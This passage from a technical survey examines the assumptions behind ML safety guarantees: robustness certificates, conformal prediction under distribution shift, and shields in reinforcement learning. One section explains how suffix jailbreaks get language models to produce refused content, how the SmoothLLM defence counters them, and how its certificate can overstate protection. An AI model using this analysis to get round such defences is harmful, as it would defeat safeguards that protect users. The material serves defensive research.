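### Certificates for other kinds of change

Many changes that matter in practice don't fit in a small ball. Turning a camera slightly, for example, can change almost every pixel. A ball large enough to include the new view would also include many images that no camera movement could produce, and a network would rarely pass a test that covered them all. Researchers have therefore begun to define the perturbation set as the images that the movement can produce.

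In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) calculate how each pixel varies with the camera's position and angle, then pass upper and lower bounds on this variation to a verifier. With this method, they found systematic weaknesses to perspective changes in some networks from the yearly verification competition. They also found that a network that judges whether a runway is visible is vulnerable to camera movement.

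The new perturbation set also adds the assumptions that the scene is mostly flat (a road sign or a runway, for example), that nothing blocks the view, and that the camera's lens distortion is known. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) certify networks against small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of scale. The competition also includes a camera-movement problem, but Ladner and colleagues describe its permitted movements as "tiny".

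A patch certificate covers attacks such as stickers, in which the attacker can change the pixels in one small region by any amount. One method places blank masks over parts of the image, arranged so that at least one mask hides any patch of the permitted size. If the network gives the same label under every pair of masks, no single patch can change the final answer. In *PatchDEMUX* (2025), the guarantees are fairly strong for patches of up to about 2% of the image, weaker from 8%, and close to worthless at 32%. *CertMask* (2025) leaves patches of unknown size to future work.

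Masking behaves differently from randomized smoothing when the image already has a patch on it. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the clean image qualifies for a certificate under the older masking method, a patched copy that fools the network never does. The mask that hides the patch restores the original label, which disagrees with the label the network gives the patched copy. This prevents a false certificate but also leaves the corrected label uncertified. The paper's new method can certify that label, and it reaches a certified accuracy of 35.1% on ImageNet images with patches 16 pixels wide. Its proof still assumes that every input is either clean or has a patch within the size limit, and that the network labels the clean image correctly.

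Text is harder to certify because nobody can add a small amount of noise to a word. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) proposes removing parts of the text at random instead. *CluCERT* (2025) aims to cover changes that preserve meaning, such as swapping a word for a synonym.

These certificates apply to particular inputs, so a good score on one test set may not carry over to other data. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) tested this by training networks repeatedly from different random starting points. Networks with above-average certified robustness on one set of handwritten digits tended to do well on another, but the relationship was weak for images of frost on Mars.

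### An assumption about harmful prompts

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks add a carefully chosen string of characters, called a suffix, to the end of a harmful request. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) noticed in *SMOOTHLLM* that these suffixes often stop working when a few characters change. Their defence makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. It returns an answer that agrees with the majority, so a jailbreak gets through only if it works on more than half the copies.

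The SmoothLLM defence also comes with a certificate, but where the randomized smoothing of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter measures the vote for each image, the SmoothLLM proof derives the vote from an assumption. It assumes that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the jailbreak fails whenever at least k of the suffix's characters change. Robey and colleagues call this a simplifying assumption.

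Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested it in a controlled experiment with 500 harmful requests and two small language models from 2023, Llama 2 and Vicuna, each with 7 billion parameters. The success rate fell quickly as more characters changed, but then levelled off above zero. For one attack on Llama 2, they fitted this curve:

success rate ≈ 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

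The fitted rate stays above 1.3% however large k becomes. The rate for jailbreaks that rely on the meaning of a prompt generally fell more slowly and levelled off higher, because a sentence usually remains understandable with a few wrong letters.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore replace the strict assumption with a weaker one: after at least k changes, the jailbreak still works with probability at most ε. The strict version is the case ε = 0. If α is the probability that one altered copy is harmless, and the defence uses ten copies, then

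α ≥ (1 − ε) × P(at least k suffix characters change)

P(defence works) = Σ C(10, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)¹⁰⁻ᵗ, summed over t = 5 to 10

Here C(10, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of ten. Take one of their examples, a prompt of 240 characters with a suffix of 100. The defence changes 24 characters in each copy, and k is 8. The chance that at least eight of the changes fall in the suffix is 86.3%. The formulas then give these guarantees:

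| | ε = 0 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| One altered copy is harmless | 86.3% | 82.0% |
| The defence works with ten copies | 99.92% | 99.63% |
| Jailbreaks that may get through | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 270 |

The guaranteed success rate drops by only 0.3 percentage points, but the permitted number of successful jailbreaks rises more than fourfold. The second comparison is more useful for a service that receives many attacks.

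Even the weaker guarantee may be too optimistic, because the experiment measures ε as an average over many prompts, while the formula applies it to each prompt separately. A measured average of 5% could mean that each jailbreak works on 5% of its altered copies, in which case the vote stops nearly all of them. It could also mean that 5% of the jailbreaks work on every copy and the others on none. The vote can't stop the ones that always work, so the defence would then succeed only about 95% of the time.

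The repair also depends on the fitted curve, which differs between models and attacks. Kumarappan and Mehrotra say that developers would have to refit it for each new combination of model and attack. They assume that attackers don't adapt their suffixes to the random changes in the copies. Robey and colleagues tried attacks designed with the defence in mind and found them no stronger than ordinary ones, but this doesn't prove that the same holds for attacks they didn't try.

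SmoothLLM may still be a good defence. With more than six copies, it cut the success rate of one attack from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1%. The certificate adds little to these measurements because it depends on the k-unstable assumption, which they don't require.

### The case for a limited guarantee

Defenders of certification reply that a limited guarantee is better than none. Many earlier defences seemed to work until someone designed a stronger attack, but an attacker can change a certified answer only by making a change outside the certificate's perturbation set. *CertMask* argues that this guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence.

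Cullen and colleagues accept that even a partial improvement helps, but they worry that people will hear "guaranteed robust" and neglect other protections. They also found in earlier work that attackers can use published radii to find smaller harmful changes, so they advise developers to keep certificates confidential.

Defenders of certificates have the better argument when something other than the certificate limits how inputs can change. A manufacturer may know how much noise a sensor adds, or how far a camera can move in its mounting. If the perturbation set covers that range, the certificate rules out a real cause of error. Their argument is much weaker when an attacker can make any change that people won't notice, because a small ball around the input leaves out many such changes. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) recommends certified training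 mainly for safety-critical systems, but warns that its certificates don't generally extend to other kinds of change or to strongly shifted data.

The failures in this section come from constructed counterexamples and controlled experiments. There is little evidence from deployed systems, partly because few of them use certification. Cullen and colleagues describe certification projects as still at a low level of technological readiness.

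## Exchangeable data and the coverage of conformal prediction

Conformal prediction needs no perturbation set, but its coverage theorem assumes that the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable. That assumption can fail when the new case comes from a later year or a different hospital.

### Why the coverage theorem holds

Suppose a courier company wants 90% prediction ranges for its delivery times. It has 99 past deliveries that it did not use to fit its model. Split conformal prediction, the version that keeps calibration data separate from training data, takes these steps:

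1. Fit the model on other deliveries and leave it unchanged from then on.
2. For each of the 99 calibration deliveries, measure the error, which is the gap between the predicted and the actual time.
3. Sort the errors. Multiply the target by one more than the number of errors (0.9 × 100 = 90) and take the 90th smallest error. Call it q.
4. For a new delivery, give the range from q below the model's prediction to q above it.

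If q is 12 minutes and the model predicts 40 minutes, the range is 28 to 52 minutes.

The range contains the actual time exactly when the new delivery's error is at most q. To find the probability of this, add the new error to the other 99 and rank all 100 from smallest to largest. The company fitted its model without any of these deliveries, so if they are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is at most q if its rank is 90 or lower, so the coverage is 90/100, or 90%. For n calibration cases and a permitted miss rate α, the same argument gives

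coverage = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. This assumes that no two errors are equal, but ties can only raise the coverage.

The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution, and a bad model gets a larger q and wider ranges. The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the company might have collected. With independent deliveries and 99 calibration errors, long-run coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about three percentage points.

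The method works for labels too. The error can be one minus the probability the model gives to the right label. The prediction set then contains every label whose error, computed as if that label were right, is at most q. A popular alternative, adaptive prediction sets, adds up the model's probabilities from the most likely label down to the right one. It usually produces larger sets but spreads coverage more evenly between easy and hard cases.

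### When the errors grow

Suppose the courier's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, and the company has a large calibration set. Then q is about 1.64 standard deviations, because 90% of a bell curve lies within that distance of its centre. Now roadworks double the spread of the errors. The same q is only 0.82 of the new standard deviation, and coverage falls to

2 × Φ(0.82) − 1 ≈ 59%

where Φ is the normal distribution function. More calibration data from before the roadworks would not help, since it would only measure the old errors more precisely. If the spread had halved instead, coverage would have risen to 99.9%, so a broken assumption can also make the ranges needlessly wide.

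Misses increase by a larger factor when the coverage target is stricter. When the spread doubles, a 99% range covers only about 80% of cases, so misses become twenty times as common. For a 90% range, they become about four times as common.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a limit on the lost coverage that holds for any data:

loss of coverage ≤ Σ wᵢ × d(Z, Zⁱ) / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

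Z is the sequence of calibration cases followed by the new case, and Zⁱ is Z with the new case and calibration case i swapped. The total-variation distance d is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, so it runs from 0 to 1. The user chooses a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each calibration case before seeing the data. In ordinary conformal prediction, every weight is 1.

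If the data are exchangeable, swapping cases doesn't change the distribution, so every distance is zero and no coverage is lost. Without exchangeability, the ranking argument fails because the new error may be more likely than a calibration error to be among the largest. For calibration case i, the difference between those two probabilities is at most d(Z, Zⁱ), and averaging over the calibration cases gives the bound. The bound also holds when the distances are computed from the errors instead of the full data, and it is then often much tighter because changes in features that the model ignores don't affect the errors.

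In the roadworks example, the distance between the old and new error distributions is about 0.32. The bound permits a loss of up to 54 percentage points, while the actual loss is 31. Because all the calibration deliveries come from one distribution, the definition of total variation gives a better limit, which is that no event's probability can change by more than 32 points. But the general bound also covers calibration cases that differ from each other or depend on each other. Nobody can calculate that bound exactly for a real application, because the distances depend on unknown distributions.

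Barber and colleagues also tested the effect of exchangeability on its own. They predicted how much electricity flowed between two Australian states at 3,444 points in time during the late 1990s. With a 90% target, a version of conformal prediction that doesn't split the data covered 85.2% of the true values. When they shuffled the same records into a random order, which makes them exchangeable, coverage rose to 89.9%.

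### Image models and a pandemic

Coverage can fall much further. In *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, Kasa and Taylor (2023) calibrated several image classifiers on half of ImageNet's validation photographs, with a target of 90% coverage. All reached about 90% on the other half. On ImageNet-V2, a newer collection that its creators designed to resemble the original as closely as possible, coverage ranged from 77% to 90%, depending on the network and the score.

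The researchers also lowered the contrast of the original photographs in five steps. With the simplest score, coverage fell from 81% at the mildest step to 7% at the strongest for ResNet-50, and from 85% to 28% for ViT-B, a more accurate network. Both networks are now old, and Kasa and Taylor found that more accurate networks generally lost less coverage.

Artificial corruptions can't show how much coverage a business would lose in a real upheaval. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) studies this loss with supply-chain records from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Lee trained models for eight tasks, such as predicting an order's payment terms, on data from before February 2020. The calibration data came from February to July 2020, and the test data from after July. The target coverage was 90%, and Lee repeated each experiment with 50 random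 starting points.

| Task | Importance of the top input | Coverage, February–July 2020 | Coverage after July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 54.2% | 90.8% | 13.7% |
| Shipping condition | 50.7% | 93.5% | 21.8% |
| Shipping point | 48.8% | 91.2% | 72.7% |
| Sales group | 47.3% | 83.6% | 12.4% |
| Sales office | 42.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Delivery terms, per item | 28.9% | 95.0% | 83.7% |
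| Plant | 23.9% | 92.0% | 81.4% |
| Delivery terms, per order | 23.7% | 95.5% | 87.0% |

The losses ranged from 0.1 to 77.1 percentage points, although all eight tasks spanned the same months. This was a controlled experiment on historical records, so no company was relying on these prediction sets.

Standard drift detectors found a shift in every task, but their readings were almost unrelated to the size of the loss. The model's dependence on its single most important input, which Lee measured before looking at the test data, predicted the loss better. In the shipping-condition and sales-group tasks, that input was the ID number of the sales document. The training and test periods shared only about 2% of their ID values, so the models had learned from numbers that rarely appeared again. The sales-office model also depended heavily on one input, the sales organisation, but most of its values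 stayed the same.

In the three worst tasks, the models also became more confident as their coverage fell sharply. Someone monitoring only for rising uncertainty would have missed these failures.

Lee reports a rank correlation of 0.85 between dependence on one input and lost coverage, across these eight tasks and eight from other fields. That figure probably overstates how well the measure predicts lost coverage. Four of the outside datasets had no real shift to reduce coverage, and all four had low dependence on one input. Among the other four, the measure correctly flagged one collapse of 82 points and missed an average loss of 16 points. It also predicted losses poorly for random forests and neural networks, with correlations of 0.30 and 0.43 on the supply-chain tasks.

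Lee repeated the exercise with data from 2018 and 2019, and no task lost more than about two points. This suggests that the pandemic period mattered more than the passage of time, although the training period was also shorter.

Retraining every quarter raised coverage by 18.9 points for shipping condition and 15.5 points for payment terms, but only from 0.0% to 2.2% for sales group. Lee tried this with a single random starting point, and none of the gains is statistically significant after correcting for testing three tasks.

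### Medicine, language models and toxicology

Tests in medicine usually show smaller losses of coverage. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage* reports that a classifier with a 90% target covered 90.4% of test images from its original source and 84.2% of images from an outside collection. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* moved a pancreatic-cancer classifier from one group of patients to another, where the best of four conformal methods reached 85.3% coverage against a 95% target.

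A detectable shift doesn't always reduce coverage below the target. In *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction*, a statistical test showed a difference between 789 outside lymphoma samples and the original data. At the 95% level, the conformal method made 26 errors, or 3.3%, within the permitted 5%. *Beyond Heuristics* reports sets that were too wide rather than too narrow on chemical data that were probably not exchangeable.

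Coverage is much worse in computer security, perhaps because attackers change their methods. *The dashboard says “perfect”* describes network-intrusion detectors trained on one year's traffic and tested on another's. The basic detector had a 90% coverage target but averaged 15%, and 26% when the training and test years were swapped. A version with modified inputs fell to 1.6%.

Operators often store a language model's numbers with fewer digits to save money, or change its temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are. Making such changes after calibration changes the scores, which breaks exchangeability even if the questions and the trained model stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight language models on four benchmarks under twelve such configurations. They found that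 tests using the same settings as calibration can substantially overstate the coverage users will get, by an amount that varies between models and datasets.

Some developers use conformal prediction to filter false statements out of a language model's answers. The filter splits an answer into separate claims, scores each one and deletes those below a calibrated cutoff. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested this kind of filter by using a language model to turn claims into plausible falsehoods, then adding these to the test answers. As the share of false claims rose, the accuracy of the filtered answers dropped sharply below the target. This constructed counterexample shows that the scores don't reliably separate convincing falsehoods from facts, but it doesn't show how often ordinary answers contain so many falsehoods.

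Toxicology data change gradually over the years as laboratories test new kinds of chemicals and revise their methods. In *Studying and mitigating the effects of data drifts on ML model performance*, Morger, Garcia de Lomana and colleagues (2022) trained models on older public data for twelve biological targets linked to toxicity. Each prediction set could contain "active", "inactive", both or neither. With an 80% target, coverage was 81% on held-out data from the same period but 56% on compounds published at least five years later.

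The researchers then applied models trained on public data to compounds from the chemical company BASF. Coverage fell to 47% for liver toxicity and 50% for a test of genetic damage. The 50% is an average of 99% coverage for compounds that don't cause such damage and 0% for those that do.

### Average coverage and coverage for each class

The coverage theorem guarantees average coverage over all cases. Average coverage of 90% could mean 95% for nine-tenths of patients and 45% for the rest. This can happen even when all the theorem's assumptions hold, including exchangeability.

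Kasa and Taylor measured the gap on photographs of about 1,080 plant species, most of them rare in the data. Average coverage was almost exactly 90%, as the theorem guarantees, but between 43% and 74% of the species had coverage below 90%. Some of these shortfalls are due to chance, because many species had very few test images. Others are too large to be chance, because coverage averaged between 46% and 74% when every species counted equally.

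The usual remedy is to calibrate each class separately. The ranking argument then applies within each class if its new and old cases are exchangeable. This takes a lot of data, because each class needs enough calibration cases of its own. On the plant photographs, separate calibration with adaptive prediction sets left only 2% to 7% of species below the target coverage. But the average set contained between 332 and 690 species, too many to be of much use in identifying a plant.

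*Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (Sharma and Dutta, 2026) examines what happens to individual classes when the data shift too. It tests CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, which match images to written descriptions and so can sort images into categories without special training. Sharma and Dutta calibrated the models on ordinary photographs from 1,000 categories, then tested them on sketches from the same categories.

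With a 90% target, average coverage was about 86% for all three models, and coverage was zero in the worst categories. Between 10% and 12% of categories had coverage below 70%. In simulations of a valid method, almost no categories fell that low by chance. Larger versions of the models were more accurate, but the share of categories below 70% hardly changed.

Sharma and Dutta then tried several repairs. These are the results for CLIP:

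| Calibration method | Uses labelled sketches | Average coverage | Worst category | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff for all categories | No | 86.2% | 0% | 26.7 |
| A cutoff per category, from photographs | No | 87.3% | 0% | 45.3 |
| A cutoff per group of similar categories | No | 83.0% | 0% | 29.6 |
| Conf-OT, which aligns scores for photographs and sketches | No | 89.8% | 0% | 27.9 |
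| A cutoff per category, from sketches | Yes | 91.1% | 75% | 39.2 |

Conf-OT nearly restores average coverage, but the average doesn't show how low coverage remains in the worst category. Raising the target to 99.9% didn't solve this problem either. Coverage in the worst category reached only 31%, with prediction sets that contained 453 of the 1,000 categories on average.

The categories with low coverage were mostly those that the models recognised badly in sketches, but performance on photographs was almost no use for predicting which categories these would be. Only labelled sketches helped much, and even 15 per category, or 15,000 in all, raised coverage in the worst category to just 53%.

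Sharma and Dutta measured coverage, not harm. Missing a sketch's category hurts nobody, but the same pattern could be dangerous in medicine. *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* reports roughly the intended coverage on familiar eye images, but too little on two outside datasets. On one of them, the failures were concentrated among patients with severe disease.

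### Why nobody can guarantee coverage for each individual

Patients might reasonably want a 90% guarantee for people with exactly their age, blood pressure and test results. Such a guarantee is impossible without assumptions about the distribution of the data (Barber, Candès and colleagues, *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, 2019). If the features vary continuously, any method that offers this guarantee for every distribution must return trivial sets, according to *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025).

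Suppose a method predicts a narrow range for a patient with a particular blood pressure. Suppose also that a second population differs from the first only in a tiny interval around that blood pressure, where the right answers lie far outside the range. If one person in a million falls in the interval, 99 calibration cases will include nobody from it about 99.99% of the time. The method then receives the same kind of data from both populations and gives the same narrow range, which is wrong for a patient with that blood pressure in the second population.

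A method that works for every population has to allow for all such possibilities, so its set must contain each possible answer at least 90% of the time. A program could achieve this by returning every possible answer nine times out of ten and an empty set otherwise, but its output would be useless.

A useful range requires an assumption that rules out the second population, for example that errors change smoothly with blood pressure. Coverage for a limited number of large groups avoids the problem because each group can supply its own calibration data.

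### Repairs and what they assume

The most direct repair is to collect new labelled cases and recalibrate. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports recalibrating a classifier with 1,000 outside images and reaching 90.2% on another 1,000 from the same collection. The guarantee still depends on exchangeability, now between future cases and the new calibration set. Statistical tests on incoming data can help developers decide when to recalibrate again.

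Recalibration doesn't improve the underlying model. When Morger and colleagues recalibrated their models on more recent compounds, average coverage on the newest ones rose from 56% to as much as 77%. But the share of compounds that got a single answer fell from 83% to 73%, and those answers were still right only about two-thirds of the time. On the BASF genetic-damage data, coverage rose from 50% to 74%, but the share of compounds that got a single answer fell from 94% to 40%.

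Weighted conformal prediction can manage without new labels. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration case a weight proportional to

w(x) = frequency of x in the new data / frequency of x in the calibration data

Suppose 20% of a hospital's calibration patients were over 70, but 40% of its new patients are. Each older patient's error gets a weight of 40/20 = 2, and each younger patient's error gets 60/80 = 0.75. The method calculates its cutoff from the weighted errors.

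This correction replaces exchangeability with two other assumptions. The frequency ratio must be known or accurately estimated, and the relation between a patient's features and the right answer must not have changed. The method could not restore coverage in the roadworks example, where the same deliveries became harder to predict. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a similar correction for label shift, in which diseases become more or less common but each disease looks the same as before. In the pancreatic-cancer study, class-by-class calibration achieved 84.7% coverage with or without weighting, against a target of 95%.

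Another approach is to widen the prediction sets enough to maintain coverage under any shift up to a stated size. Gibbs and Candès, whose work is described below, attribute such a method to Cauchois and colleagues. Like a robustness certificate, the guarantee holds only within the limit the user sets, and the old data do not show how far the new data will shift.

Barber and colleagues use weights that the user fixes in advance. For data that drift over time, each case might get 0.99 times the weight of the next, so that older errors count for less. If the data are independent and their distribution changed abruptly k cases ago, coverage falls by at most 0.99ᵏ, which is 37 percentage points after 100 new cases and 5 points after 300. The user has to be right that recent cases resemble the next one more closely than old cases do, but doesn't need to know the exact shift.

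Smaller weights also leave less usable data, which tends to make the ranges wider. In the electricity experiment, weighting raised coverage from 85.2% to 89.0%. The researchers also used 2020 US presidential election results from counties in the Eastern time zone to predict the change in Democratic votes in other counties. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 74.3% of those other counties. Weights based on how similar the counties' populations were in 2016 raised this to 82–84%, still short of the 90% target.

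Adaptive conformal inference drops assumptions about the data altogether and gives a weaker guarantee in return. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the miss rate that the method aims for after every prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − errₜ)

Here α is the miss rate the user wants, αₜ is the rate the method aims for at step t, and errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. The step size γ controls how fast the method reacts. With α = 10% and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.45 percentage points, which widens the next prediction set, and each success raises αₜ by 0.05 points. αₜ stays level only if there are nine successes for every miss.

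If αₜ falls below zero, the method returns every possible answer, which can't be a miss, so αₜ rises again. If it goes above one, the method returns an empty set, which always misses, so αₜ falls. This keeps αₜ within fixed limits, and the total number of misses therefore can't stray far from the target. Over T predictions,

|actual miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γ × T)

This bound holds for any sequence of data, even one chosen by an opponent. With the values above and a starting target of 10%, the right-hand side is 181/T, which allows a gap of up to 18 percentage points over 1,000 predictions and 1.8 points over 10,000. At one prediction per stock-market trading day, 10,000 predictions would take about forty years.

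The method can do much better than this worst case. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the volatility of twelve stocks and found that it performed well on all of them. It kept close to 90% coverage for the mortgage company Fannie Mae through the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed method failed. They chose to display four stocks because the fixed method clearly failed on them, so these examples don't show how often it fails.

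*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the guarantee weaker because it holds only on average over the stream of data. The misses could all occur in the same month. Gibbs and Candès also proved a bound on short-term performance, but it needs three further assumptions, including that the size of the shift is known. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), they write that none of the three is reasonable in practice. Their newer method does not need these assumptions, but turning its bound into short-term coverage still requires coverage to change smoothly with αₜ.

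Lee tried adaptive conformal inference on the three supply-chain tasks that failed worst. It recovered 48 to 72 percentage points of coverage, but mostly by making the prediction sets very large. For sales group, the sets contained 74% to 89% of the 459 possible answers. Lee judged only the shipping-condition sets usable, which contained about 30% of the 45 possible answers.

The method also needs the true outcome soon after each prediction. A stock's volatility is known the next day, but a doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, and a company may never test a chemical that its model ruled out.

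## A correct model of the environment in safe reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, each action changes the situation the system faces next, so a shield's guarantee assumes that its world model describes these changes correctly.

### How engineers compute a shield

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain the method with a delivery drone that flies over a grid in windy weather. Each cell of the grid is a state, and the cells that contain buildings are unsafe. A program works backwards from these cells:

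1. It marks every unsafe state as dangerous.
2. It looks for states where, whichever action the drone takes, the wind could push it into a dangerous state. It marks these as dangerous too.
3. It repeats step 2 until it finds no more. All the remaining states are safe.

During training and use, the shield permits an action only if every possible result is a safe state.

If the drone is in a safe state, step 2 did not mark that state, so at least one action keeps the drone among safe states whatever the wind does. The shield permits only such actions, so the next state is also safe, and the same argument applies to every later move. The drone therefore never reaches a building, however badly the learning program chooses, even if that program is a neural network too large for any verifier.

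A shield, which blocks actions that could be unsafe, relies on a model of the environment to predict the possible results of each action. If a gust can carry a drone two cells and the model allows for only one, the shield can permit an action that crashes the drone into a wall.

The same thing can happen with a number. Suppose a car's shield assumes that full braking slows the car by 8 m/s². From speed v, a car that brakes at a rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 20 m/s this is 400/16 = 25 metres, so the shield lets the car come within 25 metres of an obstacle before it forces the brakes on. If the road is wet and the car really brakes at 6 m/s², its speed after 25 metres is

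√(20² − 2 × 6 × 25) = √100 = 10 m/s

If the brakes are a quarter weaker than modeled, the car hits the obstacle at half its original speed. Even if they are only 1% weaker, it hits at 2 m/s. Rewarding the car for driving faster also encourages it to use all the room the shield leaves, so it may encounter this error often.

### Never, rarely and on average

The drone's shield gives an absolute guarantee because it treats the wind as an opponent that always does its worst. If the opponent is strong enough, no action is safe and no shield exists. A probabilistic shield uses the probabilities of different gusts instead. It calculates the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps that the drone can achieve from state s:

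x(s, h) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × x(s′, h − 1)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the model's probability that action a leads from s to s′, and x is 1 in every unsafe state. The shield permits an action if, with the safest possible choices afterward, the probability of reaching an unsafe state is at most a threshold ε. In one of Könighofer and colleagues' demonstrations, the drone took a long detour around a building when the threshold was zero, while thresholds of 3% and 5% let it take a shorter path between buildings.

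This shield applies the threshold ε separately at every step, so the risks can add up. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of causing a crash and ε is 10%. The shield permits the action again each time the drone survives, and over four attempts the probability of a crash is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. To limit the total risk, a shield has to track the risk the drone has already taken.

Constrained reinforcement learning provides a weaker guarantee. Developers assign a cost to each unsafe event and train the system to keep its expected total cost within a budget. A system with a budget of one unit per run meets it even if it incurs 100 units in one run out of every hundred, provided it incurs none in the others. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues point out in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that such a limit can permit rare catastrophic failures.

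The best-known method of this kind, constrained policy optimization (CPO), dates from 2017. Its theory bounds how far each update of the system's behaviour can exceed the budget. But *Runtime Safety through Adaptive Shielding* (Kwon, Topcu and colleagues, 2025) notes that the working algorithm enforces a linearized cost constraint, which replaces the true cost with a straight-line approximation near the current behaviour. Suppose the true cost is x², the system is at x = 1, and the budget is 1.44. The straight-line approximation is 1 + 2(x − 1), which reaches 1.44 at x = 1.22. The true cost there is 1.49, so an update to that point exceeds the budget.

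Oh and colleagues compared CPO with other methods in Safety Gymnasium, a successor to OpenAI's 2019 Safety Gym benchmark. A simulated car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or walls in one task, and circle quickly inside a walled square in the other. Over equal amounts of training, CPO had the most safety violations of the four methods on the first task. On the second, it had the second most, behind an ordinary learner whose runs ended after a violation.

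Kwon and colleagues also tested CPO in Safety Gymnasium. They set a cost limit of zero and trained for 2 million steps, while Oh and colleagues' main comparison stopped at 100,000 or 150,000. CPO kept violations low, but on several tasks it learned too little to be useful. The difference in training length may explain much of the disagreement, since CPO learned slowly in both studies. Neither experiment shows how many violations the straight-line approximation caused, because a barely trained car will also hit things.

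The other two methods in Oh and colleagues' comparison used safety filters, which work like shields but apply directly to continuous quantities such as position and speed. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by an emergency manoeuvre, and permitted the action only if the car could reach a known safe state, such as a standstill. It allowed no violations in five training runs on each task. The other filter relied on a neural network's estimate of which states were safe, and allowed some violations, though fewer than CPO and the ordinary learner. These experiments support the theorem when the filter can predict the car's movements correctly. They don't show what happens when its predictions are wrong, because the car existed only in simulation.

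### Hidden physical parameters

A robot's weight or the friction of the floor may differ from the values in the model. Kwon and colleagues built a shield that estimates such differences from the robot's recent movements. It predicts where each proposed action will take the robot and uses a form of adaptive conformal prediction to put a margin Γ around the prediction. If the robot must stay more than a distance d from obstacles, the shield looks for actions with a predicted distance above d + 2Γ. One Γ covers the error in the robot's position and the other the error in the obstacle's.

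The researchers trained simulated robots with gravity and other physical parameters scaled by factors between 0.25 and 1.75, then tested them with more obstacles and with factors from 0.1 to 0.25 and from 1.75 to 2.5. Two standard methods, which penalise unsafe behaviour more heavily when it exceeds a set limit, earned high rewards but had high violation rates, even though they were given the true parameters. The new shield, combined with a training objective that favours safe actions, had low violation rates and still earned good rewards.

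The theorem for this shield allows more violations than its 2% setting suggests:

long-run violation rate ≤ δ + e × (1 − δ)

Here δ is the failure rate of the margins, which Kwon and colleagues set at 2%, and e is the share of steps at which no action passes the shield's test. The bound is 2% if e is zero, 11.8% if e is 10%, and 100% if no action ever passes.

To save time, the shield predicts only one step ahead, which could make e large for a fast vehicle. A car at 20 m/s that checks its position every tenth of a second moves two metres between checks, so a one-step shield could let it come within a few metres of a wall, where no action is safe. Kwon and colleagues say that complex tasks can use longer predictions, and their training objective also discourages the robot from entering such positions.

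The proof also assumes that prediction errors within each run are exchangeable. Kwon and colleagues justify this by keeping the hidden parameters fixed during a run and collecting new calibration data over its first 100 steps, before the shield uses the conformal margin. The assumption would fail if the hidden parameters changed during a run, such as when a car drives from dry tarmac onto ice.

### Things the model left out

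In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) put a safety filter on a robot arm. The arm's controller is a neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. It learned from demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning, but the filter's guarantee depends on a model in the same way.

The filter uses a control barrier function h, which is positive in free space and zero on the surface of any obstacle. It changes the network's command as little as possible while enforcing

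rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

If h were the distance to the obstacle and α were 2 per second, the arm could approach at up to 20 cm/s from 10 cm away, but only 2 cm/s from 1 cm away. It would slow down as it came closer and never touch the obstacle.

The researchers tested each version in 1,600 simulated episodes:

| Filter | Episodes without a collision | Tasks completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|
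| None | 23.1% | 18.3% |
| Covers the arm only | 76.7% | 38.0% |
| Covers the arm and the object it holds | 91.2% | 52.1% |

When the filter's model left out the held object, the share of episodes with a collision rose from 8.8% to 23.3%. Even 8.8% is more than the theory permits, since Wilkinson and colleagues say a filter with complete coverage should in principle allow no collisions. They name three causes for the remaining collisions, each of which breaks an assumption. The filter can't avoid obstacles that the cameras never saw, held objects sometimes slip in the gripper, and the simulator treats some objects as larger than they look. When the arm touches the invisible edge of such an object, it no longer moves at the speed the filter commands.

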